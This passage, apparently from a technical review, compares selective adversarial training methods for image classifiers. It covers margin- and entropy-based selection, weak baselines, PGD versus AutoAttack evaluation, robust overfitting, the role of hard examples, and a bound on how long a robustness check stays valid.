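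To check that the score gives a meaningful ranking, Asante and colleagues looked at its distribution on CIFAR-10. At epoch 12, the median was 0.223, the 99th percentile 0.662 and the maximum 2.793, and the top 30% included images from all ten classes. The score therefore varies between images, and high scores aren't confined to one or two classes. But random scores from a long-tailed distribution would pass the same test, so it doesn't show that high-scoring images are more vulnerable. Asante and colleagues don't report a direct check, which would attack a sample of images and compare how often the predicted label changes for high-scoring and low-scoring ones.

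### How much the attacked images count

The two groups also combine the losses differently. Write S for the chosen images, B for the number of images in the minibatch, and x′ for an attacked image. Ye and colleagues average the loss over the attacked images, and add a second average over the whole minibatch in its unchanged form:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}L(x'_i)+\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}L(x_i)$$

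Asante and colleagues use each image once, either attacked or unchanged, and divide everything by the size of the minibatch:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{B}\Big[\sum_{i\in S}L(x'_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\notin S}L(x_i)\Big]$$

The constant λ sets how much the unchanged images count. With λ = 1, the attacked images carry half the total weight in the first formula, whatever the selection share, but only as much weight as their share in the second. If 20% of the images are attacked, the second formula needs λ = 0.25 to give them half the weight. Neither group states its λ, so it is unclear how strongly either one trained on the attacked images.

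### Two tests of the same rule

Ye and colleagues tested their methods on MNIST with a four-layer network and on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, both in per cent. All three selective methods attacked 25% of each minibatch.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.98 / 0.00 | 89.27 / 11.55 |
| Random selection | 97.37 / 88.98 | 71.28 / 30.23 |
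| Gradient matching | 98.26 / 90.77 | 73.48 / 32.19 |
| Margin-based selection | 98.11 / 91.25 | 79.32 / 40.25 |
| Full adversarial training | 97.78 / 91.14 | 78.73 / 38.02 |

On CIFAR-10, margin-based selection beat random selection by 10 points and full adversarial training by 2.2 points. Gradient matching beat random selection by only 2 points, despite its more elaborate scoring method.

Asante and colleagues compared their method with random selection, margin-based selection and informed data selection. They used a small network for MNIST and a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, for the other datasets. The table gives robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, averaged over three runs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for attacking 20% of each minibatch and the second is for 30%.

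| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random selection | 91.82 / 91.66 | 31.95 / 31.00 | 10.22 / 8.73 | 8.79 / 7.83 |
| Informed data selection | 89.19 / 93.35 | 29.52 / 32.21 | 13.21 / 13.23 | 7.72 / 7.39 |
| Margin-based selection | 91.60 / 92.32 | 31.92 / 31.46 | 12.83 / 13.37 | 5.85 / 6.05 |
| Augmentation-guided | 93.52 / 93.74 | 38.49 / 37.85 | 18.27 / 18.74 | 12.90 / 13.70 |
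| Full adversarial training | 93.86 | 36.09 | 14.21 | 8.81 |

Augmentation-guided training performed close to full adversarial training on MNIST and better than it on the other three datasets. Its clean accuracy was also higher, for example 47.56% compared with 43.54% on CIFAR-100 at a share of 20%. On CIFAR-10 at the same share, it led by 2.4 points, while results varied between runs by only about 0.3 points for both methods.

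Margin-based selection, though, lost its advantage. In its creators' test on CIFAR-10, it beat random selection by 10 points and beat full adversarial training. In the later CIFAR-10 test, it matched random selection and was more than 4 points behind full adversarial training. It did better than random selection on CIFAR-100 but worse on Tiny-ImageNet-200.

### What might explain the conflict

Random selection scored 30.23% in the first test and 31% to 32% in the second, with nearly the same clean accuracy, so the differences between the two setups can't have had much overall effect on it. This suggests that the two groups applied the margin rule differently.

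Asante and colleagues describe ranking images by margin, which they define without the absolute value. If their program attacked the images with the lowest margins, it would have started with those the network got most badly wrong. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 74%, so if the program attacked 20% of each minibatch, it could have attacked almost only misclassified images, which Hua and colleagues found doesn't help. On MNIST, where the network gets only about 1% of images wrong, the program would still have attacked many images near the decision boundary, and margin-based selection did fairly well there. It did worst on Tiny-ImageNet-200, where the network misclassified more than two thirds of the test images. CIFAR-100 doesn't fit this explanation, because the network misclassified more than half of those images and margin-based selection still beat random selection.

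The loss function could also have contributed. If Asante and colleagues trained the margin baseline with their own loss, the attacked images may have counted for much less in training than Ye and colleagues intended. Asante and colleagues don't specify which loss that baseline used, or whether it started with the two random epochs. Chance probably played a smaller part, since the margin baseline varied by only 0.8 points between runs in the second test, although Ye and colleagues give no such figure for their own runs.

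Asante and colleagues also tested informed data selection under unfavourable conditions. They kept 20% or 30% of the pool, whereas Mendonça and colleagues kept half on CIFAR-10. At 20%, its clean accuracy fell to 44.66%, while every other method was above 71%. Informed data selection also attacks every image, whatever share it keeps, so the methods weren't compared at equal effort.

The random baselines also have a problem, because their clean accuracy was lower than that of full adversarial training in all ten comparisons across the two papers. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, so a network that trains mostly on unchanged images should have higher clean accuracy than one that trains only on attacked ones. On Tiny-ImageNet-200, for example, attacking a random 20% of the images gave a clean accuracy of 28.97%, compared with 37.18% for full adversarial training. On all four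 of Asante and colleagues' datasets, attacking 20% of the images at random also gave higher robust accuracy than attacking 30%.

The random baselines may have trained only on the attacked images in each minibatch. They would then have learned from far fewer images per epoch. If so, the gap between random selection and the better methods comes partly from training on more images, and the choice of images may matter less than it seems.

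### The full-training baselines were weak

Both claims to have beaten full adversarial training depend on how well the groups carried it out. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same attack settings as both groups. Their best network had 81.8% clean accuracy and 53.3% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. The two groups' baselines for full adversarial training reached 38.02% and 36.09%, about 15 and 17 points lower. The selective methods that beat those baselines reached 40.25% and 38.49%, also far below 53.3%.

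Differences between the test attacks explain little of this gap. Rice and colleagues used ten steps instead of 40 or 50, which makes their test somewhat easier, but comparable networks do well under AutoAttack, which is much harder. A PreAct-ResNet-20 with plain full adversarial training kept 45.19% accuracy under it in Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments. By April 2026, RobustBench listed two networks of ResNet-18 size, trained with improved methods but no extra data, at 51.06% and 52.48%.

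Rice and colleagues also found that adversarial training can go on for too long. They trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first cut and then declined, a pattern they call robust overfitting. In a larger network, robust accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.6% by the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%.

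Overfitting doesn't explain the weak baselines, because their clean accuracy was also low, at 78.73% and 73.87%. These networks seem to have been trained too briefly. Neither group states the number of epochs, but the latest snapshot that Asante and colleagues analyse is from epoch 16. Their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network reached only 83.46% clean accuracy, compared with 94.78% for a larger ordinarily trained network on RobustBench. They also report that full adversarial training took 19 minutes. Completing 200 epochs in that time would have required almost 100,000 passes per second, which is probably more than a single graphics processor can do.

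On CIFAR-100, Rice and colleagues' network had 28.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD at its best and 21.4% at the end of training, after overfitting. Asante and colleagues' baseline had 14.21%, and their own method, augmentation-guided training, had at most 18.74%. Rice and colleagues' network scored slightly higher, 18.95%, under AutoAttack, which is a harder test than the one Asante and colleagues used. That score ranked last of the 38 entries on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 in April 2026.

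Gains in adversarial training have depended on a weak baseline before. TRADES reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement over plain adversarial training. Using the same test attack, Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with plain adversarial training by keeping the best version of the network instead of the last one. They concluded that stopping at the right epoch could match the gains of nearly all later improvements to plain adversarial training.

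The selective methods may still be useful for short training runs, since both groups found an advantage over their own baselines. In a short run, a network that trains partly on unchanged images may learn faster. But the natural alternative for short runs is single-step attacks on every image, which take 2 units per image, compared with 3.5 for ten-step attacks on a quarter of the images. RobustBench lists two PreActResNet-18 networks trained with single-step attacks, with 43.21% and 43.93% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than any that either group reported for CIFAR-10 under PGD.

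### Why PGD results are not enough

Ye and colleagues say they tested with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, but their tables contain only results for 40-step PGD. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network also kept 11.55% accuracy under this attack, although forty steps with a budget of 8/255 should make an ordinarily trained network misclassify nearly every image. Asante and colleagues' undefended network kept 0.00% under 50 steps, and the one on RobustBench keeps 0.0% under AutoAttack. The attack may have been weaker than described, or the test code may have had an error, and either could make the figures for the defended networks too high.

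The MNIST settings are also uncertain. Ye and colleagues give a single budget, 8/255, for both datasets, but the accuracy of their undefended MNIST network fell to 0.00%. This suggests a much larger budget for MNIST, probably the usual 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

Asante and colleagues' attack clearly worked on undefended networks, whose accuracy fell to zero or very nearly zero, but it could still miss weaknesses in the defended ones. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) show how this can happen when training concentrates on images near the decision boundary. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, they trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several such methods, including GAIRAT and MART. Almost all of these methods beat plain adversarial training under 20-step PGD but did worse under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

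These methods attack every image and then vary how much each one counts, but the result can be close to selection. GAIRAT bases the weight of an image on κ, the number of attack steps, out of K, needed to flip its label:

$$w=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\big(\lambda_G+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big]$$

When K = 10 and the adjustable constant λ_G is zero, an image has a weight of 0.98 if it flips after three steps and 0.02 if it flips after seven. An image that never flips has a weight near zero.

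Kanai and colleagues examined the logit margins of attacked training images to find the cause. With plain adversarial training, the margins formed two groups, one near zero and one much larger. With the boundary-focused methods, nearly all the margins were close to zero. These methods had reduced the margins of the easy images, making them easier to flip, without increasing those of the difficult ones.

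Small margins can also weaken PGD attacks. When the logits are close together, the cross-entropy loss spreads its gradient over all the wrong classes. Suppose the logits are 1.2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Of the gradient that goes to the wrong classes, 73% pushes the image towards the second class and 27% towards the third, whose logit is much lower. If the attacker multiplies all three logits by 10 before computing the loss, more than 99.9% goes to the second class, which is the most likely to overtake the first. The prediction doesn't change, because the logits stay in the same order. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this attack on GAIRAT, reports that it lowered robust accuracy by a non-negligible amount, and calls GAIRAT's robustness under ordinary PGD only apparent.

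Like GAIRAT, margin-based selection concentrates on images with small margins, and in most minibatches it gives confidently classified images no adversarial training. It could well have the same weakness as GAIRAT, because training on unchanged easy images keeps their margins large at the images themselves but not necessarily elsewhere in the perturbation box. Augmentation-guided training selects images by a different score, so it is less comparable to GAIRAT, but it also leaves most of each minibatch unattacked.

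Focusing on boundary images can still improve robustness under AutoAttack. Kanai and colleagues used cross-entropy loss for easy images and a different loss for those with small margins. The second loss scores each class separately, and in a simplified model of training it eventually makes the margin twice as large as weighted cross-entropy does. Their networks beat both plain adversarial training and the boundary-focused methods under AutoAttack. The method attacks every image, so it saves no attack steps.

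## Do points that are never attacked become robust too?

Selective training leaves some images unattacked, so it works only if the robustness a network learns on attacked images spreads to the others. Some of it must spread, because adversarial training makes networks more robust on test images, which aren't used in training. But unlike a test image, an unattacked training image is one the network trains on in its unchanged form, and the network may learn to classify it using details that an attacker can easily alter. The methods described so far can't isolate the effect of never attacking an image, because they may skip an image in one epoch and attack it in a later one.

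In *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) chose which examples to attack before training began, a method they call subset adversarial training. They split the training set into a set A, which they attacked every time, and a set B, which they always used unchanged.

### A split fixed in advance

The training objective adds the loss on the attacked images of A to the ordinary loss on B:

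$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\Big[w_A\sum_{i\in A}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)+w_B\sum_{i\in B}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

Both weights, w_A and w_B, are normally 1, so every image counts equally. The main experiments limit the Euclidean length of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel value. The limit for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 0.5, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of an image equally, each can change by only 2.3 brightness levels, but the attacker can also make larger changes to a few pixels.

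Losch and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 for 200 epochs with seven-step PGD. They ran AutoAttack on a tenth of the test images after each cut in the learning rate, kept the most robust version of the network, and scored it with AutoAttack on the other nine tenths. Their results are therefore more reliable than the PGD figures for fixed-share selection.

They split the data either by class or by individual image, and ranked the classes and images by difficulty. To measure difficulty, they trained a classifier without attacks and computed the entropy of its predictions for each image after every epoch. An image's difficulty is its average entropy over all epochs, and a class's difficulty is the average over its images. Because entropy doesn't depend on the true label, an image that the classifier confidently mislabels counts as easy.

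### Attacking a single class

In the most extreme test, A contained only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 5,000 images. The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy the other nine classes gained over ordinary training, for three budgets.

| Attacked class | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58.0 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| Dog | 35.6 | 34.9 | 14.1 |
| Bird | 55.6 | 34.3 | 9.1 |
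| Deer | 59.0 | 34.2 | 8.4 |
| Frog | 39.5 | 28.4 | 6.9 |
| Horse | 33.1 | 27.3 | 5.4 |
| Plane | 27.7 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Ship | 30.6 | 24.5 | 5.6 |
| Truck | 29.3 | 21.9 | 7.0 |
| Car | 27.6 | 17.1 | 3.1 |

An ordinarily trained network has almost no robust accuracy at ε = 0.5, so this robustness came from attacking a single class. Attacking only cats gave 37.8% robust accuracy on the other classes, still far below the roughly 72% that full adversarial training achieves on them. The spread of robustness to unattacked classes also weakens quickly as the perturbation budget grows.

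Cats, dogs, birds and deer have the highest entropy, and at the two larger budgets, attacking them helped the other classes most. Similarity between classes mattered less than expected. Attacking birds gave trucks a robust accuracy of 56%, while attacking cars gave them only 35%. In ImageNet-200, a larger dataset, the hardest classes include spatulas and syringes and the easiest include flamingos, so being an animal doesn't by itself make a class hard.

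The attacked class often ended up more robust than under full adversarial training. When only deer images were attacked, deer had a robust accuracy of 84%, up from 60% under full adversarial training, but cats had only 8%. The network may learn to treat attack patterns as a sign of deer when only deer images carry them, which would help deer and hurt the other classes.

When A included more classes, choosing the hardest classes first worked better than choosing at random on CIFAR-10, until A held eight classes. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, choosing at random did about as well on the whole test set, although attacking hard classes still made the unattacked classes somewhat more robust than attacking random ones did.

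### Attacking part of every class

Splitting by example worked much better. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when A contains the images with the highest entropy, whatever their class.

| Share attacked | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.1% | 91.9% |
| 20% | 59.1% | 91.2% |
| 30% | 63.3% | 90.5% |
| 40% | 64.9% | 89.7% |
| 50% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 89.2% |
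| 100% | 69.0% | 89.2% |

Attacking half the images gave 96% of the robust accuracy of attacking all of them, and attacking the other half added only 2.7 points. Attacking 5,000 images spread over the classes gave 52.1% robust accuracy, compared with 39.0% for attacking the 5,000 cats. Attacking half the images also came close to full adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. ImageNet-200 has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and leaves out classes that closely resemble each other, so the result there is weak evidence about the full dataset.

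With seven attack steps, an attacked image takes 8 units of computation and an unattacked one takes 1. Attacking half the images lowers the average from 8 units per image to 4.5. Training the ordinary classifier used to rank the images would add about 1 unit per image if it ran for as many epochs.

That ranking was largely unnecessary. Choosing images at random worked about as well as choosing the hardest ones on all three datasets and at all sizes of A, and results varied little between random draws. Choosing the easiest images gave much lower robust accuracy. Losch and colleagues had expected closeness to the decision boundary to matter most, but they concluded that it plays a smaller part and that the variety of the attacked images probably matters more.

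Clean accuracy rose here as the attacked share fell, as one would expect when the network trains on every image. In the fixed-share experiments of Ye and colleagues and of Asante and colleagues, however, attacking a random part of each minibatch gave lower clean accuracy than attacking everything. This difference makes it more likely that the random baselines in those experiments left the unattacked images out of training.

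With 40% of the images attacked, using TRADES on set A raised robust accuracy from 64.9% to 66.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 85.6%.

Losch and colleagues repeated the example split in the ℓ∞ norm, which most selective methods use, with a budget of 8/255. They found broadly the same pattern, except when they attacked only the hardest 10%. Robust accuracy then fell to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attacking only the easiest 10% or a random 10% didn't cause this collapse. They compare it to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness seen in training with single-step attacks. More attack steps and a smaller step size made the problem less severe but didn't remove it.

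### Robustness on a new task

A network's features, the values it computes before its final layer, can also be used for a task with different classes. Losch and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200 with only part of the training set attacked, froze the features, and trained a small new classifier on them for another dataset. Robust accuracy on the new dataset depended heavily on the weight on A. With ten of CIFAR-100's classes attacked and equal weights for all images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 8%. Setting w_A to |B|/|A|, which gave the two sets equal total weight, raised it to 30%.

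Giving A even more weight worked better. In the version they adopted, A had twice the total weight of B when A held 10 classes, rising to ten times when it held 90. With 10 classes in A, B was nine times as large, so each attacked image counted 18 times as much as an unattacked one. With 90 classes in A, the ratio was only about 1.1.

With this weighting, attacking 30% of the source images gave nearly the same robustness on the new task as attacking all of them. This held for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and from ImageNet-200 to both Caltech-256 (everyday objects) and Flowers-102 (flower species). On Flowers-102, attacking randomly chosen images consistently worked better than attacking those chosen by the entropy ranking. For transfer to SVHN (house-number digits), attacking 10% of CIFAR-100 matched full adversarial training, but robust accuracy was only about 20% in both cases.

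However, the heavier weight severely lowered both robust and clean accuracy on the classes in B on the source task. The features had become more robust, but the network's final layer evidently no longer classified examples from those classes well. Replacing that layer removes the problem, so these results support selective training more for pretraining than for a network that must keep its original task.

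### Robust overfitting and hard images

In most of these experiments, attacking harder images was at least as useful as attacking others. Studies of robust overfitting seem to suggest the opposite. In robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described, robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while it still rises on training images. Ordinary training shows little or no robust overfitting.

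Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, asked which training images cause this overfitting. They measured an image's difficulty by its loss under attack, averaged over all epochs, and divided CIFAR-10 into ten groups from hardest to easiest. A ResNet-18 fitted the easy groups first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard groups, while the error on attacked test images began to rise.

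They also trained networks on only 10,000 images, with equal numbers from each class and a pixel budget of 8/255. Test performance declined during training on random images but not on the easiest ones. On the hardest images, adversarial training failed and the overfitting was even worse, although ordinary training on the same images reached a reasonable test accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output changes as its input changes. The bound was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest. Such bounds can be very loose, but the difference fits the idea that learning hard images makes a network's output change more sharply.

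Their simplest theoretical model is a linear classifier for two classes that lie on opposite sides of the origin. The data form several clusters, and r_k is the distance of cluster k from the origin, so a small r means hard examples. After training on cluster l alone, the error under attack on a test point from cluster k is

$$R_k=\Pr\big[Z>r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big]$$

where Z is a standard normal variable and g(r_l) measures how closely the learned direction matches the true one. Training on an easier cluster gives a larger g. Suppose r_k = 2, and g is 0.9 after easy training and 0.5 after hard training. Without an attack, the errors are 3.6% and 15.9%. With ε = 0.5, they are 9.7% and 30.9%, so the gap grows from 12 to 21 points.

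Liu and colleagues added images to the training set from easiest to hardest and found that the harder images still helped as long as training stopped early. They also sped up training by reusing each image's perturbation from the previous epoch, and gave less weight to images whose correct class had a low probability under attack. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%.

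### Removing the hardest images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, went further and deleted the hardest images, which they defined as those the network misclassified most often during training when the images were unchanged. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on all of CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, removed 10,000 images, and continued to epoch 110. The learning rate dropped at epoch 100, so the network never trained on the deleted images at the lower rate. They measured robust accuracy with A³, a strong adaptive attack that serves the same purpose as AutoAttack.

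| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Removing more than about a fifth made robust accuracy decline again. In a second set of runs, Lee and colleagues removed only the hardest tenth and varied the budget. Each cell shows robust accuracy before and after removal.

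| Budget | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.80% → 52.56% | 54.08% → 54.64% |
| 4/255 | 71.96% → 72.64% | 73.50% → 73.32% |
| 2/255 | 83.04% → 82.70% | 84.29% → 83.69% |

The gain is small at 8/255 and becomes a loss at 2/255. Even at 8/255, it appeared only under A³; accuracy under PGD fell slightly for both training methods. The tables don't show how much results varied between repeated runs, so differences of half a point could be due to chance. The class mix may also explain part of the gain, because the hardest images come mostly from a few classes. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of each class instead, TRADES reached only 54.22%, almost the same as with no removal.

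They argue that the network can fit hard images only by memorizing them. A network whose training set included the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while one trained without them got 0%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had picked images that networks tend to get wrong. It is more convincing that when they gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust accuracy after 200 epochs fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%, and that deleting the images raised it to 48.81%. The true labels of these images therefore seem to add very little robustness.

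Their theory describes the same process in a linear model. Normal examples have a feature that attacks can't reverse. Hard examples lack it, but have a "memorization feature" that reveals their label during training and is unreliable afterwards. With m normal and n hard examples, adversarial training gives the two features the weights

$$w_{\text{robust}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},\qquad w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

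With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, the weights are 0.97 and 0.24. The theorem that robust accuracy falls as n rises depends mostly on its assumptions, which define hard examples as having no robust feature. On normal test examples, the decline also requires the model's constant term, b, to be nonzero. If b is zero, shrinking the weight on the robust feature never changes the sign of the output, so the hard examples don't reduce robust accuracy on normal ones.

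Keeping the hard images with softer labels worked better than deleting them. Lee and colleagues lowered the target probability for the correct class from 100% in proportion to each image's difficulty, down to 50% for the hardest image. Robust accuracy rose to 54.03%, and clean accuracy stayed at 87.13%. Softening all labels equally gave only 51.99%. Reducing the weight of hard images in the loss raised robust accuracy to 53.20%, but Liu and colleagues' weighting scheme lowered it to 21.93% in the same kind of training.

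### How far the findings conflict

The three studies use different definitions of a hard image and treat the images differently.

| Study | A hard image has | Hard images | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losch and colleagues | high entropy under an ordinary classifier | attacked | trained on unattacked |
| Liu and colleagues | high average loss under attack | attacked | removed, in the subset tests |
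| Lee and colleagues | frequent errors when unattacked | removed | attacked |

The most similar experiments agree. Lee and colleagues trained a network on only the 10,000 hardest images, using attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 8.68%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Training on the 10,000 easiest images instead gave 39.56%. This matches the failure in Liu and colleagues' subset test and the 0% robust accuracy that Losch and colleagues found when they attacked only the hardest tenth of the images in the same norm. Losch and colleagues' network also trained on the other 90% of the images without attacks, but this didn't prevent the failure.

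The size of the attack budget may explain part of the remaining difference. In the main experiments of Losch and colleagues, models given full adversarial training withstand the attack 69% of the time, compared with 52% in the 8/255 runs of Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues also found that deleting hard images helped less with weaker attacks. At 4/255, only plain adversarial training still gained from it, and at 2/255 neither training method did. A model may be able to learn a hard image without memorizing it when the attack is small, but only by memorizing it when the attack is larger.

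The benefit of deleting hard images also depends on the stage of training. Deleting the hardest tenth gained 2.7 points after 200 epochs, when the network had overfitted, but only 0.8 points in the 110-epoch runs. Losch and colleagues kept the most robust version of each network, which removes much of the damage that fitting hard images late in training could do.

It is less clear how much the definition of a hard image matters. Wrongly labelled images can have low entropy, so the entropy ranking may leave out some of the worst cases. But Losch and colleagues got similar results on CIFAR-100 when they ranked images by signed prediction variance, which uses the label. With 10% of the images attacked, robust accuracy was 22.3% with this ranking and 21.0% with the entropy ranking. The definition made more difference in the pruning experiments. Deleting the images that were hard for ordinary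 networks raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by 0.17 points, while deleting those that the adversarially trained network itself kept misclassifying raised it by 0.56.

Subset size explains another part of the apparent conflict. The hardest half of a dataset includes many only moderately difficult images, which could provide most of the benefit. The harm in the pruning experiments came from the hardest fifth at most. The studies are therefore compatible with attacking a broad mix of images while not attacking those the network persistently gets wrong. BulletTrain's results without attacks on outliers also fit this approach, but neither Losch and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested it directly. Deleting an image also removes its unattacked version from training, which probably explains much of the lost clean accuracy.

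### Images that serve accuracy and images that serve robustness

An experiment from 2023 comes closer to this, because it reduced the training pressure for robustness on hard images and kept the ordinary loss on them. Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, score each image by a running average of the probability that the network gives the correct class under attack:

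$$c^{\,t}=\alpha\,c^{\,t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,p_y(x')$$

They call the 30% of images with the lowest scores accuracy-crucial and the 30% with the highest scores robustness-crucial. In tests of several adversarial training methods, robust accuracy on the first group was only around 15%, while clean accuracy on the second was around 95% or higher. The methods differed mainly in their clean accuracy on the first group and their robust accuracy on the second.

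To find out what each group contributes in training, Ge and colleagues changed the two parts of the TRADES loss separately:

$$\lambda_{acc}\,L(x,y)+\lambda_{rob}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The second part of the loss, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the TRADES penalty on predictions that change under attack. The two parts usually have weights of 1 and 6. The experiment used a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with one weight changed for one group of training points after epoch 50, when the learning rate first dropped.

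Raising λ_acc from 1 to 1.5 on the accuracy-crucial images improved clean accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also greatly reduced clean accuracy. The same changes on the robustness-crucial images had little effect, since the network had already learned those images well. Hard images can therefore contribute to robust overfitting through their ordinary loss as well as through the attacks on them, so leaving them unattacked might not be enough to prevent it.

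Changing λ_rob showed more clearly where attacks help most. Lowering it on the accuracy-crucial images raised clean accuracy more, and reduced robustness less, than lowering it on the robustness-crucial images. Raising it worked best on the robustness-crucial images, although a visible effect there required a much larger change, from 6 to 18. Ge and colleagues therefore recommend ranking images from lowest score to highest and increasing λ_rob with rank.

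Earlier methods also differ in how much they emphasize robustness on the accuracy-crucial images. MART and GAIRAT emphasize it more, and both had worse robust overfitting than TRADES in Ge and colleagues' comparison. Friendly adversarial training, which stops an attack soon after the label flips, emphasizes it less and reduced the overfitting.

The recommendation to favour easy images doesn't carry over directly to selective training. Ge and colleagues attack every image, so the network trains on the full variety of attacked examples however they are weighted. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the easiest images, robust accuracy was well below what a random choice gave. A selective method that strictly followed the ranking would lose that variety, and if it chose images only once, it would also miss those that become vulnerable later in training.

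## How does a point judged robust become vulnerable again?

A robustness check tests a point against the network's current weights. All images share those weights, so updating them on one minibatch also moves the decision boundary near other images. A point that was robust before the update may be vulnerable after it, and a training method that still treats it as robust is using an outdated result.

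Hua and colleagues point out that a robust example can become a boundary example, or even an outlier, when the network becomes more robust in another part of the training data. A more accurate check doesn't prevent this, because even a formal proof of robustness applies only to the network's weights at the time of the check.

### A point that loses robustness while its loss falls

For example, a linear model with weights w = (w₁, w₂) and no bias predicts the label +1 when w·x is positive. The point x = (0.5, −0.3) has the label +1, and the budget ε is 0.3. The linear formula gives the point's worst-case margin as w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|).

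With weights (2, 0), the margin at x is 1, and an attacker can reduce it by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The worst-case margin is 0.4, so the point is robust. If training then moves the weights to (3, 1.5), the margin at x rises to 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05, but an attacker can now reduce it by 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35. The worst-case margin is now −0.3, so the point is vulnerable.

| | Weights (2, 0) | Weights (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
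| Margin at x | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Loss at x | 0.313 | 0.300 |
| Worst-case margin | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Robust radius | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Margin at (0.2, −0.3) | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Rechecking the unchanged point would miss the problem, since its margin went up and its loss went down. Rechecking an old adversarial variant could miss it too. With the first weights, (0.2, −0.3) was one of the worst points in the box. The model still labels it correctly with the new weights, but now mislabels (0.2, −0.6).

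Updates on a single other point could cause this whole change. With the logistic loss used in the table, an update on a point with label +1 moves the weights in the direction of that point. The change in weights, (1, 1.5), is 2.5 times (0.4, 0.6), so repeated updates on a second point at (0.4, 0.6) would produce it. The second point's worst-case margin rises from 0.2 to 0.75, so it becomes more robust while the first point becomes vulnerable, as Hua and colleagues describe.

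Training on a point without attacking it still pulls the weights back, but only weakly. If the first point were attacked at the new weights, it would move to (0.2, −0.6), and an update on the attacked point would lower the second weight 4.4 times as fast as an update on the original.

### How many updates can a verdict survive?

Some simple reasoning, which goes beyond the papers on these methods, gives a lower bound on how long a verdict stays true. Let m be the worst-case margin at the time of the check. Suppose this margin changes by at most Λ for each unit of distance that the weights move. If η is the learning rate and no gradient is longer than G, each update moves the weights by at most ηG. After N updates, the worst-case margin is therefore at least

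$$m-N\,\eta\,G\,\Lambda$$

This is above zero, so the verdict still holds, as long as

$$N<\frac{m}{\eta\,G\,\Lambda}$$

In the linear example, Λ is the length of the longest input in the box, (0.8, −0.6), which is 1. With m = 0.4, G = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the verdict is guaranteed to hold as long as there have been fewer than 4 updates. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit rises to 40. The bound is conservative. It guarantees the verdict only until the weights have moved by 0.4, but on the path from (2, 0) to (3, 1.5), the point stays robust until they have moved by about 1.03.

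An attacker can choose a different perturbation after each update, but this doesn't increase Λ. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2022) proves that if the loss under every fixed perturbation changes by at most σ per unit of weight change, then so does the worst-case loss. The same proof works for the margin.

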